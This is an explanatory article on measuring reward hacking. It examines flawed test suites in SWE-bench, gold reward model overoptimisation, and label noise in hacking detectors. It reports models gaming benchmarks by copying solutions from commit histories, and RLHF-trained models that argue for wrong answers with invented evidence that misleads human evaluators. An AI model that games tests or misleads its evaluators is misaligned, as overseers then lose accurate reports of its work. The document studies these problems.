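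METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 68% to allow for this strictness, and the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

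Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which T omits rather than measures wrongly. An experimenter who only cares whether code runs can disregard the second group. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

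None of these audits shows that a model deliberately targeted gaps in the tests. But a policy trained on those tests would earn full reward for each bad patch that passes.

### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many errors in the other direction. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

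In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One such task describes a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues.

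The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5% to 10%. When maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. METR's result and the 59.4% can both be right, because METR's sample included failures by weaker models, whose patches are more often wrong, and an unfair test goes unnoticed until it rejects a valid patch.

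Unfair tests also create an exploit, because a model can pass them by remembering the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Hiding T from the agent gives little protection when the solution is in the agent's training data.

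OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Those models gamed the benchmark directly, without any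 training on its tests.

Adding tests to catch bad patches can make a test suite reject good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the new tests in *SWE-ABS* initially depended on details of the developers' patch in 53 of 500 tasks, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. It recommends judging a stronger test suite by both the bad patches it catches and the good ones it still accepts.

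### Why training on the true reward does not reveal its flaws

Many experiments include a baseline policy trained directly on T. Laidlaw and colleagues describe theirs as impossible in practice but useful as an upper bound on performance. The table gives the true reward of each policy, with the gridworld a small simulation of a robot watering tomatoes:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on P alone | Best penalised policy | Trained on T |
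|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The last column is informative about P. Since training on T produces a high T, the low values for training on P aren't due to an impossible task or a learning method that doesn't work. But the column reveals nothing about whether T is sound, because T also does the scoring. If training on T succeeds completely, the resulting policy $\pi_T$ satisfies

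$$J_T(\pi_T)\ge J_T(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

This holds for any T, including one with a loophole, and exploiting the loophole only makes the baseline look better. With the faulty timer that ignores unfinished trips, a policy trained on T would park on the ramp, and it would appear in a results table as the best possible traffic control. Something similar happened in Q\*bert, where the run that exploited the bug had an average score almost 16 times that of the next best run.

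In the epidemic simulator, the policy trained on T scores −2.7, far above the best penalised policy. It may handle the epidemic much better, or it may exploit gaps in the political term, such as the lack of any penalty for keeping restrictions in place. The score fits both explanations, so someone would have to look at what the policy does.

Training is also imperfect, so the baseline policy, which is trained on T, doesn't always get the highest score even on T. In the gridworld it scores 8.54, while the best penalised policy scores 9.17. Laidlaw and colleagues left the baseline entry blank for their language-model environment, where T itself proved hackable. T's values could not have revealed this, because they rise while a policy is hacking T.

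### Where the check comes close to the goal

For some tasks, a programmed standard leaves little to exploit. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in mathematics problems with a known answer, matching the answer and achieving the goal nearly coincide. A model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but a proof in a language such as Lean prevents this because a computer checks every step. If the goal is to find out whether a fixed statement is true, and the checker is sound, a proof that passes achieves it.

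The formal statement still has to express the intended claim. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function and the prime numbers, to Lean's mathematical library. They published the statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit a proof.

In the forum post *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, verified without "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof. A reader replied by quoting a line of the code labelled in a comment as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Lean can correctly check a theorem about a placeholder, but such a theorem has no bearing on the real zeta function.

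Formal specifications can bring similar precision to software. When the agents in *SWE-Proof* wrote their own formal specifications, the auditor's new tests lowered the average pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 27.0 points for specifications in EARS, a structured but non-formal format. Formal specifications thus nearly eliminated the errors that ordinary tests miss, at least as measured against the developers' patch. But they can't correct a mistaken choice of goal. A proof that a traffic controller minimises mean commute time wouldn't show that mean commute time is the right thing to minimise.

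## When the true reward is another model or a human judge

No program can check whether a summary is clear or a story is worth reading, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for tasks like these. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy P. The natural T would be people's own judgement, but measuring T throughout training takes many judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. Many experimenters therefore use a gold reward model instead.

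### The gold model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments at OpenAI. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, and defined its score as the ground truth.
2. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always won.
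3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the labelled pairs.
4. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins.
5. The gold model scored the results at successive stages of optimisation.

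The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, which grows as the two models' responses become less alike. For best-of-*n* it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score $R$:

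$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Gold scores are in standard deviations, and the starting model scores 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how readily optimisation raises the gold score at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

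With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-*n* reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at about 1,400 responses per instruction. At 60,000 responses, the gold score falls to 1.16. Halving $\beta$ would double the maximum gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the proxy. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the fall, which they mostly blame on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary responses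 that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. In their experiments, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Pan and colleagues found that larger policies hack more in their simulators. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so they may have missed such a trend.

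They write that, besides the errors they measured, overoptimisation can come from a "mismatch between the ground truth labels and the actual human intent". They call the absence of this mismatch from their experiments the main limitation of the work. Their curves therefore leave out the distance from T to U. If the gold model also overrates long answers, the value of the responses to people could peak well before the gold score does.

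They also warn that results from the synthetic set-up might not carry over to real RLHF, for instance because reward models resemble one another. They add that the curves may not hold for more capable systems that deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

### What later experiments revised

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy led to higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the gain in gold reward satisfies

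$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. No method can do better than pick the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. With $p=1$, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that a developer should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

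To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with each. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a curve based on $M$ itself. A curve based on $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment clearly shows that growth is slow but does little to identify its exact form for that proxy.

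Aouad and colleagues use "gold reward" differently in their theory and their experiments. They introduce it as an unobserved encoding of human preferences, which describes U. In the experiments, it's the output of the 70-billion-parameter model, which is a T. They call this a "real-world annotation setup", although a model supplied every label, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

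RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they suspected that the result depended on their settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that their chi-squared penalty often does better than a KL penalty, but their evidence for language models also comes from a gold model.

### A gold model that nobody wants to optimise

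Laidlaw and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a gold model is a proxy. For their language-model environment, they left out the baseline trained on T because a policy optimised hard enough could hack the gold model too.

If the gold score were the intended objective, raising it would be an improvement by definition, and nobody could hack it. So calling a gold model hackable assumes that people have some other idea of a good response. Training on a separate proxy partly protects the gold model, as it does any T. But in the design by Gao and colleagues, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it may also learn the gold model's mistakes.

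### A gold judge of short stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model for creative writing and examined it unusually closely. Their reward models are generative: they take two stories and generate a written verdict instead of computing a score for each story.

A dataset called LitBench pairs stories that people wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more Reddit votes as better. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family of language models on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 other pairs, and trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels to act as proxy judges.

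Raychev and colleagues compared two ways of training the proxy judges. Answer-Only judges learn from labelled examples to give just a verdict. Thinking judges learn through reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning first. The Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

Raychev and colleagues then used each proxy judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it. At regular intervals, the gold judge compared the policies' stories. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

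The Answer-Only recipe's judges agreed less with the gold judge than the other recipe's did, but the gold judge rated the Answer-Only policy higher in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy. The average lead was 126 points at the policies' peaks, and the statistical interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

Within the Thinking recipe, a judge with 79.2% agreement also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had conjectured that proxies with equal error on held-out labels would withstand optimisation equally well, and had found weak support for this. Given the newer results, agreement on a fixed set of examples looks like a poor guide to how a proxy performs in training.

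The experiment also showed overoptimisation. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the last 140 recorded steps in the comparison, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501.

All these results depend on the gold judge, so Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare some of the stories. In each of two settings, it chose between the recipes' stories on 40 prompts, using the policies at their peak gold ratings. It chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%.

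The gold ratings imply a much clearer preference. The table converts each Elo lead into the win rate it predicts:

| Policy and proxy judge | Lead under the gold judge | Win rate this implies | Win rate under the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion and 4 billion | 135 | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| 4 billion and 14 billion | 269 | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

Based on the leads, we would expect about 60 wins in 80 comparisons instead of 42. The evidence for a real conflict isn't conclusive, because both sets of figures are uncertain. At the low end of their intervals, the gold leads imply win rates of 57% and 68%, which fall just inside the intervals around the other judge's results. The other judge also used different criteria and ruled on each pair only once. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive and conclude that their main result holds only relative to their gold judge.

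They also read stored stories and found a defect that did not show in the gold ratings. In the setting where policy and proxy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the Answer-Only stories at the peak opened with the same line. Answer-Only's peak there was among the highest in the experiment, but the larger judge preferred its stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that the stories for almost every other prompt open with the same line. Even a more accurate judge of single pairs would therefore miss the lack of variety across stories.

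The researchers' deeper worry is that the gold judge is too closely related to the proxies. All come from Qwen3, and the gold judge uses the Answer-Only format. It was trained on stories written by people, but a policy late in training writes stories unlike any of these. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on such unfamiliar text, judges may revert to the preferences they had before fine-tuning. If the gold judge and the Answer-Only proxies share those preferences, a policy that scores well with its proxy will also score well with the gold judge, whatever people would think of the stories. The Answer-Only recipe would then win partly because its proxies resemble the gold judge.

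They haven't tested this explanation. They propose comparing the gold judge with the unmodified 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agree more on the late stories, the gold judge is probably reverting to the preferences it had before it was modified. The larger judge can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because it is also a Qwen3 model and gives only verdicts.

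The agreement figures don't establish how closely the proxy matches the human votes. The best Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of the validation pairs, and the gold judge agreed with the votes on 79%. This proxy could therefore agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% of pairs, if it differs from the gold judge only where the gold judge is right, to 96%, if it differs only where the gold judge is wrong. In the second case, the experiment would count the proxy's better judgement as error. Votes are also only a rough sign of quality, since they record which stories were popular with Reddit's readers.

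### When the judge decides whether overoptimisation appears

Changing the judge can alter more than the ranking of two recipes. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator that replaces human annotators with language models, and compares three sources of preferences. The first was 16 paid crowdworkers. The second was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving several language models different prompts, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random. The third was GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt.

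By the usual test, GPT-4 was a fine substitute for a person. It agreed with human annotators about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for agreement between people. But it was far more consistent than people are. Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency by how often one annotation departs from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of preferences | Inconsistency | Does overoptimisation appear? |
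|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Simulated pool with flipped labels | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 | No |

The researchers trained separate reward models on the preferences of crowdworkers, a simulated pool of judges and GPT-4. They then optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model and measured how often judges from the same source preferred the result to the output of an older OpenAI model. As optimisation continued, this win rate rose and then fell with crowdworkers and the simulated pool, but it did not fall with GPT-4. An experimenter who had used only GPT-4 would have concluded that developers can optimise much further than they really can, and would have rated best-of-1,024 sampling far above reinforcement learning, which contradicts the results with people.

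The comparison changes two things, because each source both labelled the training data and judged the outcome. GPT-4 may have failed to detect the damage, or its consistent labels may have produced a better proxy that did less damage. Dubois and colleagues favour the second explanation, and another of their results supports it. When crowdworkers judged all the models, the one trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50% of its comparisons, the one trained on the simulated pool's won 43%, and the starting model won 44%. Training on GPT-4's labels therefore did produce a better model by human standards. But this test covered only one stage of training for each model, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed a decline later.

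Consistent labels don't always prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues used a gold model whose labels were fully consistent, and they still found overoptimisation with proxies ranging from tiny to fairly large. Whether an experiment detects a fall in T seems to depend on the judge's consistency, the size of the proxy and the amount of optimisation.

The simulated pool worked well for ranking training methods, and its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98 with the crowdworkers' ranking. Part of this success may come from flaws it shares with people. The crowdworkers and the simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, and a gold model that imitated human judgement perfectly would have the same bias. Best-of-16 selection roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 characters to 570.

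### Whether human judgement ends the regress

Human judges can be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback. The people giving the feedback wanted it to grasp a ball, but they rewarded what looked like grasping, so the hand learned to look as if it was grasping the ball when it wasn't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens with written answers. It distinguishes between the reward used in training, the judgment of a person with limited time, and correctness. Developers often treat that person's judgment as the ground truth. Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where they could check this judgment against a better standard.

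In the reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Several people without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, after a pilot study showed that their evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

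They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, received more money for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had written an answer. Training barely improved correctness, but it changed the verdicts a great deal:

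| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the set-up.

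The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and the evaluator easily spotted its error.

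When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that models learned to mislead because of the flawed training reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these effects. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims there. They don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

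In the original paper, Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. Without the passage, the reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so its score can depend on little except how persuasive the argument sounds. Competent developers would include the passage, and their models might then learn to quote accurately.

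The critique weakens the evidence about what RLHF normally does to models, but it has much less bearing on how reliable people are as judges. Before any reinforcement learning, the evaluators already approved between 41% and 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Their verdicts on programs also correlated more strongly with the two easiest tests (0.59) than with the full set (0.49). An experiment that used these verdicts as T would have recorded an improvement when correctness had hardly changed, regardless of how the models had learned to be persuasive.

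Wen and colleagues could discover this only because they had a stricter standard, and for the reading task that standard was also human judgement. Several people set the answer key for each question, with as much time as they wanted. Human judgement can correct human judgement when the later judges have more time or information, and no further checking is needed when the passage settles the question. Open-ended instructions have no passage to settle which answer is better. In *AlpacaFarm*, a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others on only 66% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. More time would remove some of that disagreement, but some of it probably reflects real differences in what people want from an answer.

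## How errors in the standard change the results

Formulas, test suites, gold models and human judges all differ from U in some cases. How much this matters depends on what the experimenter concludes from T, because the same error can overturn one finding and not affect another.

### False alarms and missed hacking

Suppose again that U has a return on the same scale as T, and call the difference between them the error, $e(\pi)=J_T(\pi)-J_U(\pi)$. What counts in an experiment is how each quantity changes from the base policy to the trained one:

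$$\Delta T=\Delta U+\Delta e$$

An error that is the same for both policies cancels out. If a simulator adds two minutes to every commute, it overstates both policies' mean commute times by two minutes, but the difference between them is still correct.

When training has raised P, there are four possible outcomes:

| | U falls | U does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **T falls** | Hacking found | False alarm |
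| **T does not fall** | Missed hacking | Correctly cleared |

The experimenter reaches the opposite conclusion when the error changes by more than U does and in the opposite direction. Suppose training lowers U by 3 points and the error rises by 5. T then rises by 2, and the experimenter misses the hacking. The faulty timer that ignores unfinished trips causes this kind of mistake, since parking a car removes its long trip from the average. Suppose instead that training raises U by 1 point and the error falls by 4. T then falls by 3, and the experimenter reports hacking that didn't happen. Someone who gives little weight to the political cost of early restrictions would count Pan and colleagues' epidemic result as an example of this second case.

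As with the traffic scores, errors are less likely to reverse the verdict on a large change than on a small one. If $\Delta e$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, the verdict is wrong 31% of the time when U changes by half of $s$, but only 2% of the time when U changes by twice $s$. Pan and colleagues report one small change. More random virus testing in their epidemic simulator gives the policy better information, but when they increased the testing rate, the proxy reward stayed about the same and T fell slightly. T differs from this proxy by its political term, so the fall comes almost entirely from the most disputable part of T.

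A bell curve is a reasonable assumption for the error $e$ only if nothing pushes $e$ in one direction. When P and T share a loophole, training raises $e$ by favouring behaviour that exploits the loophole.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 10 of 200 trained policies lower U, and T misclassifies a random tenth of the good policies and a random tenth of the bad ones. The experimenter flags 9 of the 10 bad policies and 19 of the 190 good ones, so 19 of the 28 alarms are false.

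A faulty standard can also provoke hacking. Gabor and colleagues identified nine "ambiguous" problems among the 154 in their coding testbed. In some, the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, and in others, some test cases contradict the problem's description. In one problem the expected output is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without storing the answer or changing the tests. They saw much more hacking on the ambiguous problems. The models did cheat, but a hacking rate averaged over all the problems partly measures how often the tests are broken.

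### A detection benchmark with 74 policies

Experimenters also use T to label examples for detectors, programs that try to recognise hacking without access to T. An error in T produces a wrong label. Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, an early benchmark for such detectors, because people may observe the true reward only occasionally or never in real traffic or a real epidemic.

The researchers trained networks of different sizes in the traffic and epidemic simulators and estimated each policy's true reward from 5 traffic runs or 32 epidemic runs. One author used these estimates to label the policies acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones.

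A detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked. At regular intervals during a run, it measures the distance between how the two policies would act in the same situation. The unknown policy's anomaly score is the average or the range of these distances.

The main measure of a detector is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%. In a small benchmark, the AUROC is simply the share of pairs that the detector puts in the right order. The table gives the results for two detectors that use the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

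| Task | Problematic | Acceptable | Pairs | AUROC, mean distance | AUROC, range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted proxy | 7 | 3 | 21 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 | 7 | 63 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, velocity replaces commute time | 7 | 16 | 112 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted proxy | 9 | 3 | 27 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 | 7 | 42 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

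The 88.9% for the highway bottleneck means the detector got 24 of 27 pairs right. If the author should have labelled one of the three acceptable policies problematic, there would be 10 problematic policies and 2 acceptable ones, which form 20 pairs.

In the best case for the detector, all three of its mistakes come from scoring the relabelled policy above three problematic ones. Relabelling the policy as problematic removes those mistakes. The policy also scores above the two remaining acceptable ones, as a problematic policy should, so all 20 pairs are right and the AUROC is 100%. In the worst case, the relabelled policy has the lowest score of all, and the three mistakes involve other policies. Those mistakes remain, and relabelling adds two more because the policy now counts as problematic but scores below both acceptable ones. The detector gets 15 of 20 pairs right, for an AUROC of 75%.

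The benchmark's second measure narrows this range. The F-1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). The same detector reached 0.900 at its best threshold. If no two scores are equal, only one ranking fits both this number and the AUROC. That ranking, from highest anomaly score to lowest, is seven problematic policies, then an acceptable one, a problematic one, an acceptable one, a problematic one and an acceptable one. Relabelling the first, second or third acceptable policy as problematic changes the AUROC to 95%, 85% or 75%, respectively. A single doubtful label can therefore lower this detector's AUROC by 14 points, about as much as its lead over the range-based detector.

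F-1 scores can be misleading in such small groups. In the merging task with ten policies, every detector's best F-1 score was 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten.

Dropping the ambiguous policies avoids the most doubtful labels, but those policies are probably the hardest to classify, so the detectors may look better than they would in use. It also doesn't correct errors that affect a whole group of policies. If the author had judged the epidemic policies without the political term, some that impose restrictions early might have counted as acceptable, and a detector that flags them would have looked worse.

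### Random mistakes in the labels

Newer benchmarks are large enough that a single wrong label hardly changes the results. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962. But if the same share of labels is wrong however large a benchmark gets, its AUROC will be misleading at any size.

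Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved how large this effect is. Sort the examples into two piles by their labels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the "hacking" pile that is really clean, and $\beta$ the share of the "clean" pile that is really hacking. If the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of what they really are, then

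$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

The formula comes from drawing one example from each pile and adding up three cases. Both labels are right with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, and the detector then orders the pair as labelled with probability $\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$. Both labels are wrong with probability $\alpha\beta$, and the detector then orders the pair as labelled with probability $1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$. Otherwise exactly one label is wrong, so the two examples are really of the same kind and the detector agrees with the labels half the time.

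If a tenth of each pile is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 therefore appears to have $0.8\times0.95+0.1=0.86$, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.82. The gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, but the better detector still ranks first. The ranking of any two detectors stays the same as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1.

The shares $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much of each pile is mislabelled, and they can differ greatly from the rate at which a labeller makes mistakes. In the example with 200 policies, T mislabels a tenth of the good policies and a tenth of the bad ones. But 19 of the 28 policies in the "hacking" pile are actually good, so $\alpha$ is 0.68, while $\beta$ is only about 0.006. As a result, the detector's true AUROC of 0.95 appears as 0.64. A benchmark in which hacking is rare therefore needs far more accurate labels than a balanced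 one.

Quan and colleagues warn that a data source with noisier labels may look harder for reasons unrelated to detection. Two of their sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. The four strongest detectors tested on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. The best detector, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.878 on MALT and TRACE and 0.978 elsewhere. If the labels elsewhere are right, random labeling mistakes in MALT and TRACE with $\alpha + \beta = 0.21$ could produce the whole AUROC gap.

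Another of their results is evidence against this explanation. Random mistakes move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but the weakest detector, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, did better on MALT and TRACE (0.871) than on the other sources (0.805). The sources must therefore differ in some other way, such as the length of the records or the kinds of hacking in them.

### Mistakes that the method and the standard share

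The formula no longer applies when the detector and the labels tend to be wrong on the same examples. Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a new test against an older, unreliable one.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) works through an example in which 200 of 1,000 people have typhoid. The usual standard for diagnosis is blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's blood. It gives practically no false positives but detects only about half of typhoid cases, so in this example it finds 100 of the 200. A new test is positive for 80% of the people who have typhoid (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

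If the new test's errors are independent of blood culture's, it finds 80 of these 100 patients, and its measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. But its measured specificity is too low. Of the 900 people with negative blood cultures, 100 have typhoid, and the new test correctly detects 80 of them. The researchers count these 80 correct results as false positives.

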